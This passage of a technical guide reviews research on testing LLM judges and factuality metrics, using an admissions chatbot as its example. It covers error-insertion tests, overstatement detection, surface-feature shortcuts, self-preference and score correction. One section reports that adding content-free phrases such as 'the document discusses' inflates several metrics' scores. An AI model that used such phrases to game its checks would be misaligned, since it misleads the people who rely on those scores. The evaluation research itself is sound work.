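- Boundedness: a summary's score lies between that of an unrelated summary and that of a sound one.
- Sensitivity: the score falls as the summary becomes less faithful.
- Robustness: this holds for every type of error.
- Generality: the other conditions hold for different kinds of text.
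- Human correlation: the score agrees with people's judgments.

One study tested sensitivity by inserting one, two or three errors into human-written summaries and correlating the number of errors with the average score. Some common metrics rose with more errors when they should have fallen. For BBC news summaries with errors that didn't involve names or other entities, ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, rose from 10.76 with one error to 10.92 with three.

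A correlation based on three averages shows whether a score rises or falls, but not by how much. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, had a perfect correlation of −1.00 for entity errors. But three errors lowered its average only from 83.76 to 83.21, while an unrelated summary scored 80.08.

Inserted errors can also differ from the ones that models make, so a metric that passes an edit-based test still needs checking on real answers. FEQA, a metric based on question answering, had a correlation of −1.00 with inserted errors in the BBC summaries. On 250 model-written summaries, its correlation with the errors people found was 0.04. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from averages and the second from individual summaries, but 0.04 is low enough to rule FEQA out for those model-written summaries.

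Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, had people write the errors. Their 889 pairs of news summaries each differ by a single mistake, such as changing "has signed a new five-year deal" to "is considering signing" one. They measured consistency, the share of pairs in which the faulty summary gets the lower score. They also measured AUC, the chance that a sound summary picked at random scores higher than a faulty one picked at random, which is 50% for guessing. These are results for the 693 pairs in which the annotators had to introduce a specified type of error:

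| Metric | Consistency | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 55.9% |
| Q² | 65.7% | 64.2% |

BARTScore nearly always scored the faulty version lower than the sound one. But its scores for sound and faulty summaries overlapped so much across articles that no single threshold could separate them well. Such a metric could be useful for choosing between two drafts of the same answer, but not for deciding whether an answer is good enough to send to an applicant. These metrics are old, but the distinction between comparing two drafts and judging a single answer applies to any verifier that returns a score.

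Nearly all the metrics were worse at detecting errors when the wrong words came from the source article. This fits Godbole and Jia's finding that verifiers accept many unsupported claims that share wording with the document.

### Adding errors in steps

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores fall steadily as an answer gets worse. For each of 100 questions that people had typed into Google, an LLM paraphrased the reference answer and then wrote four more versions, each with more errors than the one before.

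For the question "Which country did the United States win its independence from?", the first altered version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August. The second changes the year to 1781. The third calls Independence Day an "unofficial event", and only the last replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

A score that fell by the same amount with each version would have a Pearson correlation of −1 with the error level.

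| Method | Model | Correlation with error level |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS factual correctness | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 |
| Claim splitting with a separate entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 |
| Judge with a single prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 |
| Judge with a single prompt | Six models, including Llama 3.3 70B | −0.62 to −0.74 |

The methods that split answers into claims did better, but the experiment can't show that splitting was the reason. The verdicts in the −0.83 result came from the entailment model, so the two Llama rows differ in more than whether answers were split. The single-prompt judges were also limited to whole numbers from 1 to 5, while the other methods could return fractions.

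The measure favours scores based on the share of correct claims. Each version changes a similar number of facts, so such a score should fall in roughly equal steps. A judge whose score dropped sharply only when "British" became "Spanish" would have a weaker correlation, even though that is the only error that makes the answer to the question wrong.

Every method checked answers against a reference answer, not source passages, so the results concern correctness more than faithfulness. The models are also old, and most are small. The experiment is a good reason to test a single-prompt judge before relying on it, but it provides little evidence of how the best current judges would do.

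### Planting errors in the passages

Editing the source passages before the model answers tests a judge on errors written in the model's own words. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) used this method with questions and passages from *GaRAGe*. For each question, an LLM chose one fact that the answer depended on and changed it in every passage that contained it. In one set of passages, the LLM changed the reported rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games after Caitlin Clark's debut from 48% to 35%. Three models answered from the altered passages, and three judges checked the answers against the original passages.

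The judges (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) flagged an error 84.6% of the time when the answer repeated only the planted claim, and 66.7% of the time when it gave both the true and the planted version. They never flagged an error when the model ignored the altered passage and gave the true version, although there were only 42 such verdicts.

The method is less efficient than editing answers directly, because only about half of the answers repeated the planted claim alone. Many of the others declined to answer or avoided the altered fact. An answer that avoids the planted error can still contain a different one. A person reviewed 25 answers that the judges had flagged even though they avoided the planted error, and found that none were false alarms. In 22 of them, the judge had found another real error.

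The 84.6% rate is encouraging for wrong names, figures and causes, which made up most of the planted errors. But only 15 of the 300 errors changed a negation or a word such as "may", so the result is weak evidence about claims that drop a hedge.

### Invariance and sensitivity to edits

Chen and colleagues tested overstated claims directly, using two measures. Let *J*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on a claim *x*, and *J*(*Tx*) its verdict after an edit *T*. Then

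*S* = P[*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)], for edits that should not change the verdict

*R* = P[*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)], for edits that should change it

*S* measures invariance and *R* measures sensitivity to edits. A judge that accepts every claim gives the same verdict before and after any edit, so its *S* is 1 and its *R* is 0.

| Judge | *S* | *R* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
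| Changes its verdict after every edit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Picks a verdict at random, with equal chances | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three judges are equally useless, but the first would get a perfect score from a team that measured only *S*, as would the second from a team that measured only *R*. Averaging *S* and *R* doesn't help, since a judge with an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0.3 would score 0.65 while missing most of the errors.

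*R* also counts changes in the wrong direction. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one small model wrote 493 pairs of responses, each with one response that met a stated criterion and one that violated it. Another small model judged each response separately. Its verdicts differed on 55.5% of the pairs. It accepted the good response and rejected the bad one in 37.7% of pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8%. It is therefore better to count the pairs in which the judge gets both verdicts right.

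#### How the experiment worked

Chen and colleagues had an LLM edit scientific sentences to claim more than the evidence justified. The LLM also made edits meant to be harmless, such as changing the format or the order of clauses. A second model checked that the facts were unchanged, and the judges came from other model families.

Three annotators judged whether each edit had changed the correct verdict. They labelled 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and on average two annotators agreed on about 85% of the pairs. The final test used 342 pairs, 246 with an overstated claim and 96 with a harmless edit.

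Two types of supposedly harmless edit, both of which added words, failed because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the edits changed the claim. *S* therefore covers changes of format, style and word order but not length, so it doesn't measure whether padding can raise a score.

A strict judge and a lenient one can't be compared fairly at their usual thresholds, because changing a judge's threshold can raise *R* while lowering *S*. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a graded score and set its threshold so that *S* was at least 0.90.

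#### Results

Across the seven judges, *S* averaged 0.945 and *R* averaged 0.319. This means the judges changed their verdicts after about 6% of harmless edits and 32% of edits that overstated the claim. They detected some overstatements but missed about two-thirds of them.

Across the judges, *R* ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same item again, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. But its verdict changed after about 8% of harmless edits, so random variation can't explain most of its sensitivity.

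The results differed greatly by type of edit. The examples below are invented to fit the admissions office, and the rates are averages over the seven judges.

| Edit | Example | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "Some programmes require an interview" → "All programmes require an interview" | 0.445 |
| Wider domain | "The grant covers tuition" → "The grant covers tuition and housing" | 0.445 |
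| Condition removed | "We waive the fee if you apply by March" → "We waive the fee" | 0.379 |
| Single observation made general | "Decisions took six weeks last year" → "Decisions take six weeks" | 0.358 |
| Wider population | "New students pay a deposit" → "Students pay a deposit" | 0.299 |
| Intensifier added | "The course improves test scores" → "The course substantially improves test scores" | 0.235 |
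| Hedge removed | "We normally consider applicants with 65%" → "We consider applicants with 65%" | 0.210 |
| Harmless: clauses reordered | | 0.084 |
| Harmless: more formal style | | 0.053 |
| Harmless: format changed | | 0.029 |

Chen and colleagues divide the overstatements into scope edits, which make a claim cover more cases, and strength edits, which make it more definite. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, with an average *R* of 0.383 compared with 0.262 for strength edits. The difference of 0.121 has a 95% interval of 0.052 to 0.189.

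The rates for each type of edit are more useful in practice than the grouping. Removing a condition counts as an edit of strength, but the judges noticed it more often than two of the four edits of scope. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues also use the grouping to explain an earlier finding that asking models to be accurate makes them overgeneralise more, but they did not run the experiment that would test this explanation.

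### Whether the result applies to support by documents

Under the strict rule adopted for the admissions office, a claim stronger than its source is unsupported. A faithfulness judge that behaved like those seven would accept most answers that repeated D2 without the word "normally".

But there are good reasons not to treat 0.319 as an estimate for faithfulness judges. Chen and colleagues count both versions of each sentence as supported and treat overstatement as a separate property. A judge with a looser rule for support might accept the stronger version even though it detected the change. The experiment also used scientific claims, and Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for their four domains. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

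The weakness with hedges is more likely to generalize than the exact rate. RT4CHART and the main judge in Mohammadi's pilot, which checked answers against documents, both missed some claims that were stronger than the source text. Selvam and Ghosh found a higher detection rate for errors that were mostly wrong names, figures and causes, which fits this pattern, though their judges and task were different.

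Models also make this error often enough for it to matter. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. An LLM judge rated between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases as more or less certain than the original. Across the study's scientific and medical tasks, most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Removing a hedge is therefore a realistic way to test whether a verifier catches the errors it will meet in use.

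### Labels that can be predicted without reading for meaning

Chen and colleagues suggest that agreement with human labels often doesn't reveal how many overstatements judges miss, because surface features such as length can predict many of the labels. They examined five public datasets used to validate judges, four of which contain pairs of responses with the better one labeled. They trained simple classifiers to pick the better response based on length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters.

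| Label set | Labels predicted correctly from surface form |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

A judge that agrees with 67% of MT-Bench's human votes does better than guessing, which would give 50%, but no better than a classifier that understands nothing in the responses. Agreement at this level therefore doesn't show whether the judge relies on length or formatting.

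Even after an attempt to control for length, a response's length can still help predict whether it is the correct choice. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from succeeding by choosing the longer response, but in the released set, choosing the shorter one is right 59.7% of the time.

Chen and colleagues recommend comparing how often the surface classifier and people agree with the labels, after correcting both for chance. The larger people's advantage over the classifier, the more room a judge has to show that it can do more than read surface form. If people agree with the labels no more often than the classifier does, even high agreement from a judge is uninformative.

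All these sets record which response is better, not whether documents support a claim, so the percentages don't apply to sets such as LLM-AggreFact. But a team can run the same check on its own labels by training a simple classifier on the claims alone, without the documents. If the classifier predicts the labels almost as well as the verifier does, the verifier's agreement with people is poor evidence that it compares claims with documents.

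Edit-based tests can have the same fault. Chen and colleagues also examined a set whose labels depended on how each response was produced, and the surface classifier was right on 99.6% of pairs. If every unsupported claim in a test is shorter than the original because someone deleted a hedge, a verifier could pass by rejecting short claims. To guard against this, a test can include harmless edits that also shorten the claim, and pairs in which only the document changes.

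### Building a small test set

An admissions office that wants to test a judge on claims from its own system could build a useful test from about 40 supported claims, using the steps below.

1. Take the claims from real answers, along with the passages that support them. Choose claims that contain hedges, conditions, amounts and dates.

2. Write unsupported versions with one change each. Start with errors the system has actually made, such as dropping "most" or "normally", omitting a condition, giving another year's fee or adding a plausible detail. An LLM can draft these. When Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare LLM-written errors with an expert's, they had no overall preference in 82.5% of 80 comparisons.

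3. Write a harmless version of each claim by changing the order, format or style. Make some of these shorter and some longer, and check that they add nothing. The LLM that Chen and colleagues used for padding kept inserting phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. Changing the prompt three times didn't stop it, but an automatic check for a list of such phrases greatly reduced the problem.

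4. For some claims, edit the document and leave the claim alone. Change the fact in every passage that contains it, and remove any other detail that would give away the original. Selvam and Ghosh also check that the new value is plausible, that the edit would change a faithful answer, and that the original passages contradict the altered claim.

5. Mix all the versions together and have three people label them without knowing which are edited. Keep a pair only if most of them agree that support changed, or that it didn't. This matters most for hedges. When people compared the certainty of original texts and their rewrites for Belem and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.25.

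6. Don't let a model decide which edits to keep. In an early version of their test, Chen and colleagues required a model to agree that each edit had widened the claim, and it rejected all 12 of the edits of strength that had passed the other checks. A test built that way would leave out the errors that judges are most likely to miss.

7. Run the complete system on every version, including the splitter. Run the unedited claims twice to see how often a verdict changes for no reason.

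8. For each type of edit, report the share of pairs in which the judge accepted the supported version and flagged the unsupported one. Alongside it, report how often the verdict changed after a harmless edit and when nothing had changed.

If the judge does badly on hedges, a more specific prompt may help. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist question about whether a summary overstates a conclusion by leaving out words such as "may" or "suggests". A team that adds such a question should test the new prompt on pairs it didn't use while revising it, and include harmless edits to check that the judge hasn't started rejecting everything.

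If a judge gets 30 of 40 pairs right for one type of edit, its success rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 86%. So 40 pairs are enough to identify a judge that misses most dropped hedges, but not to choose between judges that score 75% and 80%.

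## Testing whether the score changes for other reasons

A score that falls when an answer loses support may also change for other reasons. An answer about admissions could score higher because it copies the regulations' wording, because the judge learned the same fact in training, or because the same model wrote and judged it. Any of these can make one system look more faithful than another.

### Cases that surface features can settle

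In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, revised 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace tested six metrics that compare a summary with its source: QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers; the learned version of SummaC; the trained verifiers UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck; and GPT-4o mini, prompted to rate consistency.

Ramprasad and Wallace first trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone. These included the share of word pairs and names that the summary has in common with the source, the share of new words, and how much shorter the summary is than the source. The network's confidence is how far its predicted probability is from 0.5. Cases in the bottom 20% by confidence are medium. The rest are easy if the network was right and hard if it was wrong.

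All six metrics did best on the easy cases and worst on the hard ones. Performance fell sharply for QuestEval and SummaC, and less for UniEval, MiniCheck and GPT-4o mini. In the admissions example, "You need 6.5 in IELTS" would probably be a hard case, because it is unsupported but takes almost all its wording from D1.

The drop suggests that the metrics rely partly on surface features, but wrong labels may account for some of it. If people labelled a supported summary as unsupported, a network that predicts "supported" is marked wrong, and the case may be classed as hard. A metric that gives the correct verdict is then also marked wrong. Seo and colleagues found many wrong or ambiguous labels in some of the same datasets. A team that splits its own labelled claims this way should recheck the labels on the hard ones before attributing a drop to the verifier.

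### Corrections compared with harmless rewording

A more direct test compares how much a score changes after a correction and after a harmless edit. Ramprasad and Wallace used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and minimally corrected. They also had an OpenAI model rewrite summaries without changing the facts, for example by paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering them. Only GPT-4o mini's scores consistently rose after corrections and stayed fairly stable after harmless edits. QuestEval's scores hardly changed after corrections, and some other metrics changed more after a harmless edit than after a correction.

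One edit added an unrelated sentence from the source to a faulty summary. For most metrics, this raised the score about as much as correcting the error did, or more. This can happen even if the verifier makes no mistake, because the source supports the added sentence. Like a trivial claim, the sentence raises the share of supported claims without removing any error.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran similar tests on long documents. These are average scores for human-written summaries of court judgments:

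| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | More concise | Rewritten with negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, learned version | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's and SummaC's scores by more than a quarter, while MiniCheck's average barely changed. The drops for MiniCheck and UniEval in the last column are not necessarily faults, because many of those rewrites changed the summary's meaning, and a good metric should lower its score when that happens. An entailment model judged that 56% of the sentences rewritten with negations contradicted the original summary, compared with at most 3% for any other edit. For example, one rewrite of a scientific summary changed "remains unsolved" to "remains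 solved".

Ramprasad and Wallace also report that MiniCheck and UniEval give lower scores to equivalent negations. They used a similar prompt and only spot-checked the results, so this finding needs to be repeated with rewrites that people have checked.

Newer models seem less sensitive to most changes in wording. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models check claims against tables and figures from scientific papers. Correcting a claim's grammar or improving its fluency hardly changed accuracy, but a more cautious tone made every model more likely to answer "supported". The average increase was about four percentage points for claims the evidence supported and six for claims it refuted.

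Part of this increase is reasonable, since "about 46.6%" is easier to support than "46.6%". The increase for refuted claims is more worrying. D3 rules out refunds, so "The fee may be refunded" is no better supported than "The fee is refunded". A system that hedges everything could score slightly higher with such a judge, although the shifts were too small to change most verdicts.

### Content-free sentences that raise the score

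If a metric responds to surface features, someone may be able to raise its score with text that has no factual content. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for such text by taking the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric and finding word pairs that were especially common in them, which led to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a full sentence, varied slightly for each metric, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses."

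These phrases alone scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding one to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. The gain often exceeded the difference between summaries from large models, such as GPT-4, and those from much smaller ones. GPT-4o mini's ratings hardly changed, but a developer could rank higher on one of the other metrics without making any answer more faithful.

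The published examples help explain the increase. Ramprasad and Wallace chose them because the effect was large, so they don't show its usual size. The last column is a simple average of the two scores.

| Metric | Original claim | Added phrase alone | Both together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
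| SummaC, learned version | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score equals the average. The original claim's low score was probably just averaged with the added phrase's score, so a team could avoid the problem by judging each claim separately and discarding sentences without factual content. For AlignScore and SummaC, the combined score is higher than the average, so averaging alone doesn't explain it.

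This can matter even when nobody is cheating. Many chatbots end with a line like "This answer is based on the university's official documents." If the splitter extracts that line as a claim and the verifier accepts it, the admissions answer goes from two supported claims out of five to three out of six, and its score rises from 0.40 to 0.50. A team can test for this by adding its system's usual closing line to a few dozen answers and scoring them again.

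### When a document contradicts what the judge learned in training

GPT-4o mini was the most robust metric in these tests, but an LLM judge may accept a claim because it matches the judge's training data, even if the document states something else.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with factual claims from Wikipedia, each paired with a false variant and an article altered to support that variant. As an invented example, suppose someone alters an article to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered article supports "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" but not "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", although the second claim is true. The original article supports only the Paris claim. A judge that relied only on the document would separate the two claims equally well with either article.

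GPT-4o mini did not. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported summaries was significantly smaller with the altered articles. It rated the true but unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases with altered articles, whereas it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases with unaltered articles.

The 3.1% figure counts only the cases in which the order was reversed, so it is not the judge's error rate. A judge could give both summaries a passing score and still rank them correctly. Some of the increase could also come from altered articles that still contained details pointing to the original fact, which would give the true summary some support. Even so, the result is good evidence that this judge's verdicts depended partly on something other than the text.

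This matters most when the documents differ from what was widely published before the judge was trained. Suppose a government raises the savings required for a student visa, and the university updates its documents. A model that learned the old figure may give it in an answer, and a judge that learned the same figure may accept it. The judge would then miss the kind of error that the documents were supposed to prevent. Disputed claims pose a similar problem, since the judge may favour one side regardless of which one the documents support. Fiction does too, because many statements it supports are false in the real world. The danger is smaller for a fee that appears only on one department's webpage, because the judge is unlikely to have learned it.

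#### Stronger judges

GPT-4o mini is an old, inexpensive model. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on a related task, grading an answer against a reference answer. They replaced each correct reference with a wrong one, wrote candidate answers to match each version, and told the judges to follow the reference provided. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as an obscure name in place of a famous goalkeeper's, and others were plausible, such as another goalkeeper's name. The table shows how far the judges' accuracy fell across four sets of questions.

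| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 to 49 points | 8 to 22 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 to 49 points | 1 to 19 points |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 2 to 14 points | up to 4 points |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 points | up to 1 point |

The judges' training seems to be the cause. When the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, the drop almost disappeared. The drop was also small for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

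Lee and colleagues' results for GPT-5 don't support their broad conclusion that the problem is a fundamental limitation of LLM judges. The gap between the two versions of Qwen3 30B also suggests that a model trained to reason before answering is much less affected. Asking an ordinary model to reason is not an adequate substitute for this training. With random replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 66 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, compared with 49 without it. A more direct instruction to follow the reference helped, but accuracy still fell by 34 points.

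These figures don't carry over to checking whether documents support an answer. A reference answer may be a single name with no explanation, and a judge could reasonably suspect a mistake when the name is absurd. A document usually gives more context. Plausible replacements, which are more like a changed fee or deadline in a document, had a smaller effect.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring faithfulness. Nine models turned short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true, some were fictional, and others combined real names and dates wrongly, such as one that moved a battle from 1620 to 2013. People and LLM judges then rated from 1 to 5 how closely the sentences followed the lists.

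The main judge, Kimi K3, rated sentences higher than people did, especially when the facts were true. On average, its ratings were 0.35 points above the human score for true lists, 0.25 for fictional ones and 0.16 for false ones. Across all the matched outputs, Kimi K3 rated the models 0.05 points less faithful to false lists than to true ones, which is the difference the study set out to measure. The judge's bias towards true lists over false ones, 0.19 points, is almost four times as large, so it alone could have produced that result. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the human sample included more difficult cases than usual. A bias of this size would hardly matter to someone rejecting badly unfaithful answers.

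The choice of judge mattered even more. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the same difference was 0.18 points, which would have looked like clear evidence that models resist facts they consider false. On 108 items not used for prompt tuning, DeepSeek V4 Pro's agreement with human ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.35, compared with 0.71 for Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people slightly better than Kimi K3 on those items, but the study doesn't report whether they also gave true content higher scores.

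Telling the judge that a list was false did not solve the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro became more lenient and agreed less with people, while Kimi K3's judgments changed no more than they did on an ordinary rerun.

In direct tests, GPT-5 was far less affected by the bias than GPT-4o. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may make the bias worse, but it bases this on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicts between a text and its training when answering questions, not when judging. A team can check its own judge by changing a well-known fact, such as a national visa rule, in a copy of a document and asking for verdicts on both the old version and the new one.

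### When the same model writes and judges the answer

A judge may also favour its own answers, which researchers call self-preference. High scores for those answers don't prove self-preference, because the answers may be better. Even if the judge scores them higher than people do, it may do the same for every model's answers.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, account for both possibilities with a regression. In simplified form, it is

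judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *g* × *own*

where *own* is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. The terms *a* and *b* describe how the judge's scale relates to the human one, and *g* is the self-preference. In their illustration, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.25. If people rate two answers 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

The study applied the method to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three human ratings per answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The main estimates pool six qualities, including helpfulness and conciseness, so they don't show how much these judges favour their own answers when scoring faithfulness.

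Models may show less self-preference when the task is narrower. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate passages written by people and by models. GPT-3.5 favoured its own versions when asked about general quality, but not significantly when asked how well a passage answered a question. LLaMA 2 still favoured its own under the second prompt, despite the paper's title. Both models are old, and neither was checking claims against a source.

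#### Comparing judges on the same answer

The most relevant test is *Eval-Pair Matrix*, the July 2026 study in which Selvam and Ghosh planted errors in retrieved passages. The three judges were the same models that had written the answers, so each judged its own answers as well as those of the other two. The main analysis covers 275 questions whose planted errors passed every validity check. This table shows the share of answers with the planted error that each judge flagged:

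| Judge | GPT-5.4's answers | Grok 4.3's answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

The bottom row alone suggests that Gemini 3.5 Flash is harder on itself than on the other models. But the other two judges also caught the most errors in its answers, so those errors were probably easier to detect. To remove such differences, Selvam and Ghosh compared judges on the same answer:

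Δ = *Y*(own) − ½ × [*Y*(other 1) + *Y*(other 2)]

*Y* is 1 if a judge flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Y*(own) is the verdict of the model that wrote the answer, and the other two terms are the remaining judges' verdicts. A negative average means models flag their own answers less often than the other judges do.

For answers that repeated the planted error, the average was −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 1.7. This is good evidence against a large self-preference in detecting planted contradictions.

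The average combines different results for each model, from −3.8 points for GPT-5.4 to +6.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Comparing verdicts on the same answer removes differences in difficulty, but not in how strict the judges are. Gemini 3.5 Flash's result reflects its strictness as a judge in general, since it was also above the other judges by about eight points on GPT-5.4's answers and four on Grok 4.3's. Strictness largely cancels out in the overall average, because each model judges its own answers and also serves as a comparison judge for the other two models' answers.

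#### Flags on answers without the planted error

When an answer avoided the planted error, the model that wrote it flagged it less often than the other judges did, by 4.3 points (95% interval 2.0 to 6.6). Selvam and Ghosh don't consider this self-preference, because the judges had to flag any error, whereas the labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted one. A person reviewed 25 of the flags, and most pointed to another real error.

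But if most of these flags were correct, a judge that raises fewer of them on its own answers may be missing real errors there. The review was too small to settle this, and the other judges' extra flags may include false alarms that it didn't cover. This matters because the models made these errors themselves, while the planted ones came from the passages. A judge may be more likely to accept a false figure that it would have produced from its own training than one that someone else inserted.

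In 34.6% of their verdicts on refusals that avoided the planted error, the three judges flagged the refusal. The models wrote their answers from altered passages, some of which had become inconsistent, but the judges read the originals. "The passages don't contain the answer" could therefore be reasonable for the altered passages and false for the originals, so the figure does not show that judges wrongly penalise a third of justified refusals. Only eight of the 25 reviewed cases were refusals, which is too few to rule out a substantial rate of false alarms.

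The study used one model from each company and ran each judge once. GPT-5.4, one of the judges, also labelled which answers repeated the planted error. This result is compatible with the earlier finding by Jacovi and colleagues that judges favoured their own answers, since that test used the models' ordinary mistakes rather than planted ones.

A team that uses the same model to write and judge can run the comparison on its own documents. It needs answers from at least two models, and those answers must contain errors that the models made without being prompted to and that people have confirmed. Each model then judges every answer. If each model misses more of its own errors than the other does, the team should choose a judge from a different company.

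## Estimating error rates and comparing systems with an imperfect judge

Even a judge that favours no system makes mistakes that change the score. Suppose 900 of an admissions system's 1,000 claims are supported, and the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.70. It accepts 810 supported claims and 30 unsupported ones, so the observed score is 84%, although the true share is 90%. A team that has measured both rates on a labelled sample can calculate the true share from the observed score.

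### Correcting the score

Let *p* be the true share of supported claims. The judge accepts a share TPR of the supported claims and a share 1 − TNR of the unsupported ones, so on average

observed score = TPR × *p* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed score + TNR − 1) ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the example, this is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 0.90. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The divisor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often. The closer it is to 0, the more the formula magnifies errors in its inputs.

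### The judges of FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, which gives each response a single verdict, shows how much this can matter. Cheng and colleagues compared its two current judges with human ratings of 320 responses. They published percentages, which imply these counts:

| Judge | Grounded responses accepted | Ungrounded responses flagged | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 0.833 | 0.485 |
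| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 0.726 | 0.676 |
| Average | | | 0.780 | 0.581 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 were the two best judges by macro-F1, but Gemini missed just over half of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 missed about a third.

The benchmark averages the two judges' scores, so the average rates can be used directly in the formula. The corrected figures below were calculated from the validation table and are not published results. They apply to scores before the benchmark disqualifies evasive answers.

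| Observed score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 42% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 78% | 100% |
| 80% | 106% |

At these rates, a system that never gave a grounded response would score about 42%, and one that always did would score about 78%. A 10-point difference between two observed scores becomes about 28 points after correction. If the same rates apply to every system, the correction doesn't change their order.

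A system that scored 80% would have a corrected score of 106%, which is impossible, so the measured rates would have to be wrong for that system. They may also be wrong at the low end of the leaderboard, where OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%, both below the 42% floor. The published scores include disqualifications, but in the benchmark's first version these lowered a model's score by at most 2.9 points, so the judges' error rates for these two models probably differ from the averages in the table.

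### Uncertainty in the corrected score

The leaderboard gives most scores a margin of about two points, which covers only the choice of prompts. Lee and colleagues' interval also includes the uncertainty in the two rates. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected score is the square root of

[*s*² + (1 − *p*)² × var(TNR) + *p*² × var(TPR)] ÷ (TPR + TNR − 1)²

Here *s* is the standard error of the observed score. For a single judge, var(TNR) is TNR × (1 − TNR) divided by the number of ungrounded responses in the labelled sample, and var(TPR) is TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by the number of grounded responses in that sample.

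An observed score of 60% corrects to 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 64%. Having only 68 ungrounded responses adds a margin of about 11 points either way, the 252 grounded responses add 5, and the leaderboard's own margin becomes 6. These combine to about 14 points. This margin assumes that the two judges make independent errors, and it could be as large as 17 points if they tend to miss the same responses.

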